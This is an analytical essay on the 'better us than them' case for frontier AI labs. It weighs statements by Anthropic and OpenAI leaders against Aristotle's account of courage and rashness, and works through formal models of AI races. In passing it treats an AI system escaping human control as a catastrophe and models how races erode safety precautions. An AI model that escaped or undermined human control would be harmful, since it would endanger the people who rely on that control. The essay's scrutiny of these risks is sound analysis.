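# Courage or rashness: judging the "better us than them" case for building frontier AI

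## What the argument says and who has made it

The "better us than them" argument is that a careful developer should build a dangerous technology because a less careful one would otherwise build it or lead the field. In artificial intelligence, it is the usual defence of safety-minded labs, meaning companies that say their technology could cause catastrophe and give reducing that risk as a reason for existing, whether or not they act accordingly. The best-known examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was founded by former OpenAI staff. Both do frontier development, which means building models at or beyond the current limit of what AI can do.

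Some of the people building AI say it may kill everyone, which makes their position puzzling. When Anthropic filed for its first public sale of shares in October 2026, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risk factors filled 93 of the filing's 335 pages (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). In the same filing, the founders wrote that they had started the company in large part to help the world avoid AI's dangers. Companies that sell shares must disclose their risks, and lawyers tend to list everything, so the filing alone is weak evidence of what anyone at Anthropic believes.

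What its staff wrote that September is better evidence. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a public post saying that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) reposted it and agreed that the builders hold this belief. One of Coxon's colleagues put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

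A person can build something she fears without contradicting herself, as long as her building it lowers the danger. The argument is meant to show that it does.

### The steps of the argument

Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will build powerful AI, whatever we do.
2. Powerful AI is dangerous, perhaps catastrophically so.
3. We would build it more safely than the others would.
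4. Our taking part makes the overall outcome safer than our staying out.
5. Therefore we should take part.

The first premise is that powerful AI will inevitably arrive. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", but rejects the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling. The argument needs both claims. If catastrophe were as certain as AI's arrival, it would hardly matter who built the AI.

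The second premise, that AI is dangerous, is the reason to care who builds it and also the most obvious reason not to build it.

The third and fourth premises are separate claims, though people often treat them as one. A lab can make safer products than its rivals and still leave the world in more danger. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that three careless labs together have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful lab joins them, and its own models add only one percentage point. But its arrival sharpens the competition, so the other three cut their testing short and their share rises to 24%. The total risk is now about 25%, even though the newcomer is easily the safest lab. If the other three had copied its tests instead, and their share had dropped to 15%, the total would have fallen to about 16%. The relevant measure is the newcomer's counterfactual effect, which is the difference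 between what happens if it acts and what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can work that out just from how careful the newcomer is.

The conclusion also depends on a moral assumption that developers seldom state, that they may do whatever makes the outcome safer than staying out would. Someone can accept all four premises and still refuse to build, because they think it wrong to risk people's lives without asking them or because they know of a better option than building or staying out.

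### Arriving first, or staying near the front

Developers use two versions of the argument, which call for different conduct. In the first, the careful developer must win the race to make AI safe, because whoever first has powerful AI will shape what follows. In the second, the careful developer must be close enough to the front to study the strongest models, set practices that rivals copy, and speak to governments with some authority. The first version rules out a long delay, since a developer that loses the lead also loses its reason for building. Under the second, a developer can fall somewhat behind and still achieve its aim, but its case fails if rivals pay no attention.

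In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects the arrive-first version as a reading of his strategy. Anthropic uses "race to the top" to mean inducing rivals to copy good safety practices through competition for staff, customers and reputation. He writes that it does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", and that it works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead. He grants that it works better for the leader and that leading also speeds up the whole field, which he calls "a real tension". He is right, because the influence version also gives a company a reason to be near the front, though a weaker one. An outsider who watches a lab release one record-setting model after another may struggle to tell which version it is acting on.

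Amodei himself still appeals to being first. One of his reasons against a pause in AI development is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". So he rejects the race to be first as a description of what Anthropic is doing among companies, but keeps something close to it for states. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had described the company's course as "a middle way" between not building the technology, which would deprive humanity of its benefits or simply hand AI to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast, which would be "reckless".

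### From a 2015 email to Claude's constitution

The argument is older than either company. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit of some kind would hold the technology for the world and the staff would get start-up-like pay if it worked. The project would comply with and "aggressively support" all regulation. Musk replied the same evening that it was "probably worth a conversation", and OpenAI was founded that December. The exchange became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it from the court record, and another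 compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, has the same wording.

This is a short statement of the arrive-first version, with some of the premises missing. By asking about stopping AI, Altman implies that it is dangerous, but he doesn't say how. He gives no reason to think that Google would be careless. In support of "us," he offers a form of ownership and a promise about regulation, both of which an outsider could at least check later.

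Within about two years of OpenAI's founding, members of the "us" that had banded together against a dangerous rival had begun to view one another with the same suspicion. In September 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk and Altman that the company's goal was to "make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across the board.) They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, who led Google's DeepMind lab, could create such a dictatorship, but they also told Musk that the company structure under negotiation would let him become a dictator himself if he chose.

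*Core views on AI safety* (2023), an early statement of Anthropic's purpose, instead gives research as the main reason for working at the frontier. Anthropic argued that the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers have to watch how those methods behave as models grow. It added that if large models do prove very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it. This case also relies on the premise that others will build such models anyway. Anthropic treated rapid progress as the predictable result of growing computing power and wrote that it had to prepare for the outcomes it anticipated, not those it hoped for. Without that assumption the research case is much weaker, because there is no need to learn how to make a model safe if nobody is going to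 build it.

Anthropic also acknowledged that safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and called this "a difficult trade-off". It said the argument would no longer hold if safety proves essentially unsolvable. In that case, "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", and the company's job becomes to sound the alarm. Amodei repeated the condition in November 2026, saying that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Such an exit condition counts in a developer's favour, but how much depends on who decides whether it has been met, and here the developer decides.

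By 2026 the premise about other builders had become more prominent. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the company is developing what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. They deny that this is a contradiction and call it "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they argue, labs that put safety first should hold a place at the frontier and not leave it to developers who care less about the risks. This is the influence version of the argument, and the passage does not defend its premise that powerful AI is coming regardless. Near the end of the document they return to the bet in a less confident tone, writing that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and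 that Anthropic takes "full responsibility" for its actions regardless.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher and one of the two lead authors, had already gone further in his own name. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, from November 2025, explains why he was joining the company from a grant-making foundation. He puts the probability that AI destroys the whole future of the human species in double digits. He thinks that no developer, Anthropic included, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In his view, the medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk, probably not even for someone entirely selfish, who would do better to wait at least a few years for safety research to catch up. He writes that the "only viable justifications" for trying to develop superintelligence appeal to the possibility that somebody else will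 do it.

Amodei treats the benefits as a separate reason to build AI. If Carlsmith is right, a developer whose first premise is in doubt cannot justify building superintelligence by pointing to cures for disease. His claim covers superintelligence at the present state of knowledge, not every AI product, and he does not conclude from it that Anthropic should shut down on its own. He does think that a more prudent world would not allow any of the companies now trying to build superintelligence to continue, and that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race. He also notes how easily the "better us than them" reasoning can go wrong, as when someone says that other people will build it anyway "and I want to be part of the action".

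### Brave, reckless or self-serving

People judge the same conduct in three quite different ways. The most favourable verdict is that the builders have accepted a hard responsibility when refusing it would have been more comfortable. Amodei writes that the lack of easy answers made whether to work in the field at all a "haunting" question. He answered that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so someone who cares about the risk has reason to be among the builders.

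Coxon says the companies are "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but he did not call it fake. He is accusing the companies of recklessness, and they could be reckless even if they are completely sincere and Anthropic is more careful than its rivals.

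The harshest criticism is that the argument is an excuse. A reader who commented on Carlsmith's post accused him of straining to justify a job that he knew, deep down, to be unconscionable. Another replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the objections differently. Judging by the post alone, that reading seems fairer, because he spends much of it making the case against his new employer. Matuschak makes a more apt complaint in *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 essay. The essay does not discuss incentives, although founders, funders and employees all stand to gain from going faster, and a promise to resist that pressure needs its own defence.

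Recklessness is a fault in how someone handles a danger, and excuse-making is a fault in how someone reasons, so proof of one doesn't establish the other. A founder may be sincere and still reckless, or greedy and still happen to pick the policy that makes everyone safer.

### Founder, employee and company

The verdict can also differ between founders, employees and companies. A founder decides whether to add another competitor to the field, and chooses its structure and funders. When Altman wrote to Musk, there was no organisation to protect and no staff to let down, so he would have given up little by staying out. An employee who joins later faces a company that will exist with or without her, so she answers mainly for the difference her own work makes. The company answers for all its effects, and must do so again with each new model as the facts change. A company has no fears to master,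 so calling it brave or rash means judging the decisions of the people who run it.

Carlsmith relies on this separation. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be, and he denies that the answer settles whether he should work there. He starts by assuming that an employee strengthens the direction the institution is already taking, so working for a harmful one is normally harmful. But he argues that the good done by particular work can outweigh that harm, and he believes that some safety researchers he knows are right to work at companies he considers worse than Anthropic. He also leaves open whether work that does good on balance may still be wrong to do.

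The same separation limits what a resignation can prove. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that he means what he says, but it isn't evidence that the company has raised the risk to the world or that the colleagues who stayed did wrong by staying.

Six questions help to decide whether a developer is courageous or rash. Would the danger come anyway, and does joining in reduce it? If someone else would do it, does that remove the developer's responsibility? Whose lives are at risk, and who agreed to the risk? Is the developer acting from conviction or rationalizing? What else could a brave developer do? And what did the labs do when restraint meant giving something up? All six presuppose an account of how courage differs from mere willingness to take risks, and the classic account is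 Aristotle's.

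## The standard: Aristotle on courage, rashness and the mean

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, is about how to live well, and much of it deals with virtues of character such as courage, temperance and generosity. Aristotle defines a virtue as a settled disposition rather than a passing feeling. In his view, a moment of fear is neither good nor bad in itself, and we praise or blame people for how they are reliably inclined to feel and choose when they face something frightening.

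Aristotle's doctrine of the mean is that a virtue of character lies between two vices, one of excess and one of deficiency, at a point found by good judgment, not arithmetic. Courage lies between rashness and cowardice. Aristotle meant something more demanding than advice to be moderate, though people often read him that way. On that reading, any company that goes neither fastest nor slowest could claim to be courageous.

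### The mean is not the midpoint

In book II, chapter 6, Aristotle says that anything continuous and divisible comes in larger and smaller amounts, and he distinguishes two kinds of intermediate amount. The intermediate "in the object" is equally far from both ends and the same for everybody, as six is halfway between two and ten. The intermediate "relatively to us" is neither too much nor too little for a particular person. His example is an athlete's diet. If ten pounds of food are too much for someone and two are too little, it doesn't follow that the trainer should order six, which might be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner.

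We can be wrong about the mean "relatively to us". The beginner may be wrong to want ten pounds, because the right amount depends on his body and what he is training for, and the trainer may know more about both. Aristotle's definition of virtue adds that the mean is what a person of practical wisdom would choose, meaning someone who can judge what a particular situation calls for. He offers no formula to replace that person's judgment, and at the end of book II he writes that in individual cases "the decision rests with perception".

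Young (1996), in *The Doctrine of the Mean*, distinguishes two claims in Aristotle's doctrine that are easily confused. The first is that each virtue lies between two vices. The second is that a virtuous person aims to feel and do neither more nor less than the occasion requires. Neither claim implies that people should always be moderate. Young points out that a good-tempered person feels as much anger as a provocation deserves, and only a moderate provocation deserves moderate anger. Aristotle says that virtue, though a mean by definition, is an extreme "with regard to what is best and right". On his view nobody can be too courageous, because someone who is too bold is rash rather than courageous.

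Aristotle holds that some feelings and actions have no right amount. His examples are the feelings of spite, shamelessness and envy, and the actions of adultery, theft and murder. He says that choosing "the right woman, at the right time, and in the right way" does not make adultery right.

Scholars disagree about why these acts are exceptions. W. F. R. Hardie thought the reason lay in the meaning of the words. "Murder" already implies that the killing is wrong, so it makes no sense to ask when murder is right. Saenz Zavala, in a 2011 master's thesis, accepts this but finds it incomplete. "Cowardice" also implies that something is wrong, but there we can say what is wrong, which is too much fear. A theft need not come from any excessive feeling, so its wrongness needs another explanation. Saenz Zavala looks for one in Aristotle's account of justice and in the idea that each person has a proper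 share.

The exception matters for a developer that claims to build a dangerous technology with care. If exposing people to a risk of death without their consent is a wrong of the same kind as theft, then doing it slowly, skilfully and with good intentions does not make it brave. If it is more like driving a car or running a hospital, which also put other people at some risk, then whether it is wrong depends on how carefully and how quickly it is done. The doctrine of the mean cannot settle which comparison is better, so anyone who relies on the doctrine has to argue that point separately.

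### Fear and confidence

Aristotle says courage concerns two feelings, fear and confidence, and he treats too little fear and too much confidence as different faults. A person with too little fear has a vice with no name in Greek. He would be "a sort of madman" who feared neither earthquakes nor waves, as people said of the Celts. A person with too much confidence about what really is terrible is rash. A coward has too much fear and too little confidence. Ordinary English calls both the fearless person and the overconfident one rash, so in this report rashness means too much confidence or too little fear for the danger at hand, and cowardice means too much fear or too little confidence for it.

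In *Aristotle's Analysis of Courage*, Pears explains how fear and confidence work together. On his reading, fear is roughly the desire to avoid a harm that one thinks probable. Confidence comes later, once a person has weighed up the situation in two steps. A soldier, for example, has to ask whether saving the city is worth his death, and then how likely he is to save it.

W. D. Ross, who translated the *Ethics*, thought instead that confidence involves a desire for risk, and that Aristotle should have recognised two virtues, courage for controlling fear and discretion for controlling confidence. Pears replies that Aristotle never mentions a love of danger, and that the rash man takes too many risks because he has worked out the chances wrongly. Pears contrasts courage with an invented trait he calls "darage". People with darage run the right amount of risk for no further purpose, as a mountaineer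 or a racing driver might, whereas courage needs a further purpose, such as winning a battle or keeping a secret.

If Pears is right, someone can fear a danger as much as they should and still be rash. Suppose a founder correctly believes that an uncontrolled AI system would be a catastrophe, but thinks her team has a 95% chance of keeping control when the true figure is 60%. Her fear of the harm is appropriate, but her overestimate of her team's chances makes her rash. Many people who build AI say that they fear it, and there is good evidence that they mean it. That evidence answers the charge that they fear too little, but they may still be overconfident.

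Aristotle gives his full account of courage in book III, chapter 7. He writes that a brave person faces and fears the right things, from the right motive, in the right way and at the right time, and feels confidence under the corresponding conditions.

The right things are real and serious dangers. Being calm about losing money does not make someone brave, and some people who are calm about money are cowards in war. Strictly speaking, Aristotle calls only those who face death in battle brave. He leaves out shipwreck and illness because a drowning or sick man can neither show prowess nor die nobly. Taken literally, this would exclude office workers, so judging a technology company by his standard means extending it to a case he did not have in mind. His other conditions for courage fit that case better than the requirement of battle does.

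For Aristotle, a courageous person faces danger because doing so is noble, or because running from it would be base. He calls it cowardly to die in order to escape poverty or an unhappy love, because the person is fleeing from something. Willingness to face a terrible danger is therefore little evidence of courage until we know the person's reason for facing it.

The brave man also gets the manner and timing right, feeling and acting "according to the merits of the case". Someone who fears the right thing for the right reason might still panic, which is a fault of manner, or start to worry only when nothing more can be done, which is a fault of timing. A person who misses even one condition falls short of courage. Aristotle says there are many ways to go wrong and only one way to succeed, just as there are many ways to miss a target.

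### The rash person

Aristotle describes the rash man as boastful and "only a pretender to courage". He wants to appear brave in the face of terrible things, so he imitates the brave man where he can. He does not hold his ground when the danger is really terrible, so Aristotle calls most rash people a mixture of rashness and cowardice. They are hasty and wish for dangers beforehand but draw back once they are in them, while brave people are quiet beforehand and keen in the moment of action.

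Pears's account makes more sense of this mixture of rashness and cowardice, which sounds odd if the two are opposites. Confidence that comes from a wrong estimate lasts only as long as the estimate does. When the enemy turns out to be stronger than he thought, the rash man has no other reason to stay, whereas the brave man expected the danger and had already decided that the goal was worth it. An observer will therefore learn little from what either man says before the battle, though eagerness at that stage is a slight sign of rashness.

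Applying this to a company takes care, because a company that stops can look as if it is drawing back. Suppose a lab promises to halt work on any model that fails certain safety tests, and it halts when a model fails. It has not lost its nerve, because it has kept its promise despite losing money and position. A second lab makes the same promise when keeping it requires no sacrifice, then drops it when a rival pulls ahead. That lab is close to Aristotle's rash coward, since it spoke boldly about the danger from a distance but would not bear the loss when it came. A developer may also have good reasons for giving up a promise, such as finding that the tests measured the wrong thing, so we need to know why it broke the promise before judging it.

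Rashness resembles courage more than cowardice does. Rash and brave people both go forward with confidence, at least at first, while cowards do not. Aristotle gives two reasons why we contrast a virtue more sharply with one of its vices than with the other. One is that the vice is less like the virtue, which is why we oppose cowardice to courage. The other is that we are naturally more inclined to the vice, as with self-indulgence, because we are naturally drawn to pleasure.

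Rash people can pass for brave ones because the two look alike. Aristotle also observes that a brave man looks rash to a coward and cowardly to a rash man. So an accusation of recklessness is weak evidence until we know how the accuser generally judges danger.

Aristotle ranks rashness and cowardice by how far they lie from courage, not by how much damage they do. A rash general can lose an army that a timid one would have kept safe in camp. Where a technology might kill everyone, rashness could easily be the worse vice, even though it is more like courage.

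### Is virtue a matter of amount?

Philosophers have argued for decades over whether the doctrine of the mean is really about too much and too little. J. O. Urmson defended the doctrine in *Aristotle's Doctrine of the Mean* (1973). He held that what lies in a mean is primarily a person's settled character, and that an action or feeling is in the mean if it expresses such a character. This answers the complaint that Aristotle preaches moderation, because a person of balanced character may act drastically when the occasion requires it. Martin (1994) explains in *An Ingenuous Account of the Doctrine of the Mean* that, on this theory, each virtue has its own feeling, which people can be disposed to feel too much, too little or to the right extent. The theory seemed to lead to some strained conclusions, such as that feeling something for the wrong reasons means feeling it for too many or too few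 reasons.

Rosalind Hursthouse attacked Urmson's version in *A False Doctrine of the Mean* (1980–81). Her best-known example is the "fearless phobic", who is terrified of mice, the dark and enclosed spaces but does not fear death, pain or injury. This person may fear as many things as a brave person does, and just as strongly. Hursthouse objects that the objects of these fears are "just plain wrong", rather than too many or too few (quoted in Koehn 2012, *The Archer and Aristotle's Doctrine of the Mean*).

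Hursthouse thinks other virtues fit the doctrine of the mean even worse. An adulterer need not have too many lovers or too much desire; the affair is wrong because the woman is someone else's wife. The typical bad-tempered person flares up over trifles and lets serious insults pass, so their total amount of anger may be normal. Hursthouse also found it mysterious that each virtue should have exactly two opposing vices, rather than one or seven.

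Howard Curzer answered that the phobic person does go wrong in amount, by fearing mice too much and death too little. Giles Pearson objected that "too much" suggests some smaller amount would be fine. Koehn illustrates the problem with the remark that someone embezzled too much money.

Pakaluk (2006), in *More on the Mean*, recounts this exchange and offers what seems a better answer. He argues that we judge a fear as part of a pattern, and expect a person's fears to rise with the danger. Someone who fears a snarling dog more than a mild one, and a wolf more than a snarling dog, ought to fear the wolf more than the mild dog. By the same reasoning, someone who is terrified of a mouse ought to be more terrified of an armed enemy, which is why a person who fears the mouse but not the enemy strikes us as unreal or ill. On this account, people show too much fear when they also fear harmless things,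 and too little when they don't fear some things that deserve it.

The idea of a pattern is useful in judging AI developers because a developer may have plenty of fear but rank its fears wrongly. It may worry more that a rival will build the technology first than that whoever builds it will lose control of it. It hardly matters whether we call this too much fear of the rival or too little fear of the technology.

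Martin accepts most of Hursthouse's examples but denies that they refute Aristotle, who said that a virtue has at least two opposing vices, one of excess and one of deficiency, and left room for many more. The Greek words for excess and deficiency also mean overshooting and undershooting, and Martin compares the doctrine to a lesson in archery. One shot that falls long and another that falls short show the pupil the line on which the target lies. The lesson helps only those who already have some idea of what they should be aiming at. Martin also considers a defence on which "the mean" is just another name for what is right, but rejects it as useless, because a pupil learns nothing from hearing that bad people fail to act as good people do.

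Koehn takes the mean to be whatever is enough for some objective. An archer can draw the bow too little, too much or enough, and "enough" makes sense only if we know where the target is. It can also be a range, since there is no single correct amount of dinner. The philosopher Bernard Williams saw the doctrine as a depressing preference for moderation and thought it "better forgotten". Koehn replies that, on this reading, sometimes only a great deal is enough.

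Koehn's reading usefully makes people state their objective, but it does not fit Aristotle perfectly. Aristotle thinks that virtuous people choose good acts for their own sake as well as for what the acts achieve. Koehn admits this and considers it Aristotle's mistake. The reading also has a practical problem, since a plan for a theft can be sufficient for its objective and still be wrong.

In *Aristotle's Contrary Psychology*, Groarke (2015) answers Hursthouse by describing each virtue as a balance between two opposed inclinations, each a positive force. This description suits fear and confidence fairly well. In *Defending the Doctrine of the Mean Against Counterexamples*, Colgrove (2024) offers a general reply to critics who say that virtues such as honesty and patience do not fit the doctrine.

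Someone who wants to judge a case of courage can leave most of this open. Martin reports that Hursthouse granted that the doctrine applies to courage, though she thought this was an accident. She does not deny that a brave person has to fear the right things in the right way, only that every failure to do so is a case of too much or too little. She seems right that we could not work out which things are the right ones by measuring quantity. Aristotle gives us a list of questions rather than a number for how much risk a company may run, and a bad answer to any one question is enough to defeat a claim to courage.

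### Anthropic's "middle way"

The "middle way" that Amodei claimed for his company in September 2026 sounds like Aristotle's doctrine of the mean. The deficiency is not building AI, which would forgo its benefits and leave power to authoritarian states, and the excess is building it too fast. Anthropic stands in between, trying to show that a careful company can also succeed commercially.

Any position lies between two others if we can choose the other two. A lab that tests each new model for a month stands between one that tests for a day and one that tests for a year, but if the danger calls for two years of testing, all three are rash. Aristotle says that people at the extremes "lay claim to the middle place". Young distinguishes standing between two vices from aiming at what the occasion requires, and Aristotle argues from the aim to the position. We therefore have to know what the occasion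 requires before we can call the courses on either side vices.

The two outer positions in Amodei's sentence also differ. Building "too fast" is wrong by definition, much as murder is, so calling it reckless does not tell us which speeds are too fast. Not building is an ordinary course of action that might be cowardly, prudent or brave. Amodei gives reasons for counting it as a failure, but they concern what would happen if nobody built AI, or if nobody in the democracies did. One company staying out does not bring that about, especially if others will build AI regardless. To show that Anthropic would have failed by staying out, he needs a claim about what its absence would have changed.

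The company has critics on both sides, as Aristotle's brave man does, but this is weak evidence that it has found the mean, because a company with a muddled policy would have them too. Amodei mentions that its warnings and its support for regulation have drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and seeking rules that favour itself. Coxon thinks that it and its rivals are gambling with people's lives.

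Amodei's change of mind about the pace of AI development is better evidence that he is aiming at what the situation requires. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks. He thinks it makes sense now because AI has begun to speed up its own development and researchers can learn a great deal from current models. This is an argument about the right time to act, which is part of Aristotle's standard. It also implies that a company can stand between the two extremes and still be moving too fast. "We must slow the pace," he writes, referring to his own company as well as its rivals.

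Young uses an example from Aristotle's *Politics* to show how a middle course can be the right one. Oligarchies fined the rich for missing jury service, and democracies paid the poor to attend. A city that does both gets both groups onto its juries. A city that charged half the fine and paid half the wage would be just as much in the middle, but some rich and some poor citizens would probably stay home. Combining the two policies in full is good because it serves the whole city, and its place between oligarchy and democracy is a by-product.

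By the same test, Anthropic's course is the virtuous one only if it does what Amodei wants it to do. The world would have to be safer with the company than without it. The company would have to set its speed by what the danger allows, even when every rival is going faster. And its success in the market would have to make rivals more careful, though it could as easily make them hurry. Amodei may be able to show all of this, but not by pointing to the positions on either side of his.

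### From the conditions of courage to the six checks

Each of the six checks applies one part of Aristotle's account to someone who builds a dangerous technology because others would otherwise build it.

1. Would the danger come anyway, and does joining in reduce it? A brave person faces the right danger, with confidence that fits the facts. A man who starts a fire so that he can fight it is not brave, and neither is one who runs into a burning house where he can help nobody.

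2. If someone else would do it, does that remove the developer's responsibility? The question arises because some acts have no mean. A thief cannot excuse himself by pointing out that another thief was waiting, and a developer who points to rivals has to explain why building AI is different.

3. Whose lives are at risk, and who agreed to the risk? Aristotle says that we should have our feelings "towards the right people" as well as about the right things, and his brave man risks his own life.

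4. Is the developer acting from conviction or rationalizing? Courage requires the right motive, and Aristotle describes five states that look like courage without being it, and advises people to lean against their own bias.

5. What else could a brave developer do? Facing a danger in the right way means choosing well among the ways of facing it. If some other course would serve the same end at less risk, a noble end does not make building the brave choice.

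6. What did the labs do when restraint meant giving something up? Rash people are bold before the danger and draw back in it, so the evidence has to come from the moment when keeping a promise became expensive.

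## First check: would the danger come anyway, and does joining reduce it?

This check comes first because judging whether a developer is overconfident requires some idea of the danger it faces. A company that builds AI because others would has to be right that the danger would arrive without it and that its own presence reduces that danger. Founders who badly overestimate the chance of either are rash. The second check covers whether a rival's readiness to build excuses the company.

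### A simple model of joining

Suppose that some future AI system could cause a catastrophe and that a new lab is deciding whether to enter the field. If it stays out, others build the system with probability q, and their system causes a catastrophe with probability p. The overall risk is

q × p

If the lab joins, assume that somebody is certain to build the system. The lab gets there first with probability w, and its version causes a catastrophe with probability u. Otherwise a rival gets there first. The lab's arrival has changed the rival's risk in two ways, adding d by making the race faster and removing s by persuading rivals to take more care. The overall risk becomes

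w × u + (1 − w)(p + d − s)

The figures in this example are invented. Let q be 0.9 and p be 0.20, so the risk without the lab is 18%. The lab has a 30% chance of being first (w = 0.3) and is much safer than its rivals (u = 0.12). It adds 3 percentage points to their risk by speeding up the race (d = 0.03) and removes 2 through its influence (s = 0.02). If the lab joins, the risk is 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.7 × 0.21, or 18.3%. Joining therefore raises the risk slightly, even though the lab is much safer than its rivals and its influence makes them safer. If the lab added only 1 point by speeding up the race, joining would reduce the risk to 16.9%.

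The answer also depends on how likely the others were to build the system by themselves:

| Chance that others build it anyway (q) | Risk if the lab stays out | Risk if it joins and d = 0.03 | Risk if it joins and d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 18.3% | 16.9% |
| 90% | 18% | 18.3% | 16.9% |
| 80% | 16% | 18.3% | 16.9% |

In either case, a founder should join if they are certain that others will build frontier AI, but stay out if they think there is a 20% chance that others won't.

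Rearranging the formulas gives the condition under which joining lowers the risk:

w(p − u) + (1 − w)(s − d) > (1 − q)p

The left side is the benefit from the chance that a safer lab wins, plus the lab's net effect on its rivals. The right side is the added risk from making a likely technology certain. In the example with d at 0.03, the chance of a safer winner lowers the risk by 2.4 points, the effect on rivals raises it by 0.7, and certainty raises it by 2. Developers who want to arrive first rely mostly on w(p − u). Those who want to influence the field from near the front need s to be larger than d.

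With q at 0.9, the verdict reverses when d passes about 2.6 percentage points. Nobody can measure the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe that precisely, and people who have thought hard about p alone differ by tens of points. A founder may reasonably believe, and argue, that joining helps a little. But a founder who is sure that it helps, or a critic who is sure that it does harm, is more confident than the facts support.

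The model leaves out the benefits of AI and the timing of the danger, although a world that reaches dangerous AI ten years later may be better prepared. It assumes one system and one winner, when several companies might each build something dangerous. It treats an AI that escapes control the same as one that a dictator uses to seize power, and it gives the founder only two choices. It also treats w and u as independent, but a lab can improve its chance of being first by hurrying, which makes its own system less safe and pushes its rivals to hurry as well.

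### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of the trade-off between winning an AI race and taking care. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

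A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Imagine a team that considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is better for it than letting a rival win by e times the safety level. Against this, its AI is now more likely to fail if it wins. With n equal teams it wins with probability 1/n, so the added risk costs it ε/n. Teams go on cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

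safety = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

When μ is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. At half that enmity, two teams take full precautions, but five still run a 60% risk. The teams are no less competent in the more dangerous cases, and none wants a disaster.

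Enmity in this model roughly measures how strongly each team believes "better us than them". A developer that thinks a rival's success would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe has more reason to gamble on its own success. So the belief that makes joining seem necessary also makes the joiner less safe, even when the belief is true. It may be much worse for a dictatorship to have powerful AI first, but a company that acts on this belief has a motive to cut its own tests short. Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first is a reason for him to watch his own company's precautions more closely.

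Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that giving teams more information can raise the risk. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when each team knows its own capability, and it is also 67% when all the teams know one another's. A team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by gambling, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Adding teams can then lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

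The finding about information is the least secure of these. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that information about rivals' progress can raise or lower the danger. Rivals may learn that they are close, which tempts them to cut corners, or that they are so far apart that cutting corners gains them little. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to who wins. The 2013 model is an extreme case because the slightest lead decides everything. AI companies have so far shared customers and traded the lead, so a small lead probably matters less in the real contest, at least for now.

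### What one more lab adds

Companies that share a market may still race hard. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled labs that compete for a commercial prize when a catastrophe at any one of them would ruin them all. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

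With two labs, each puts 11% of its computing power into this research, the period lasts about 28 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, the share is 50%, the period shrinks to 18 months, and the risk is 75%. With four or five, each lab puts in as much as it can, and the risk reaches 81%. A new competitor raises the speed because each lab then takes account of a smaller share of the danger it creates and has one more rival to take business from.

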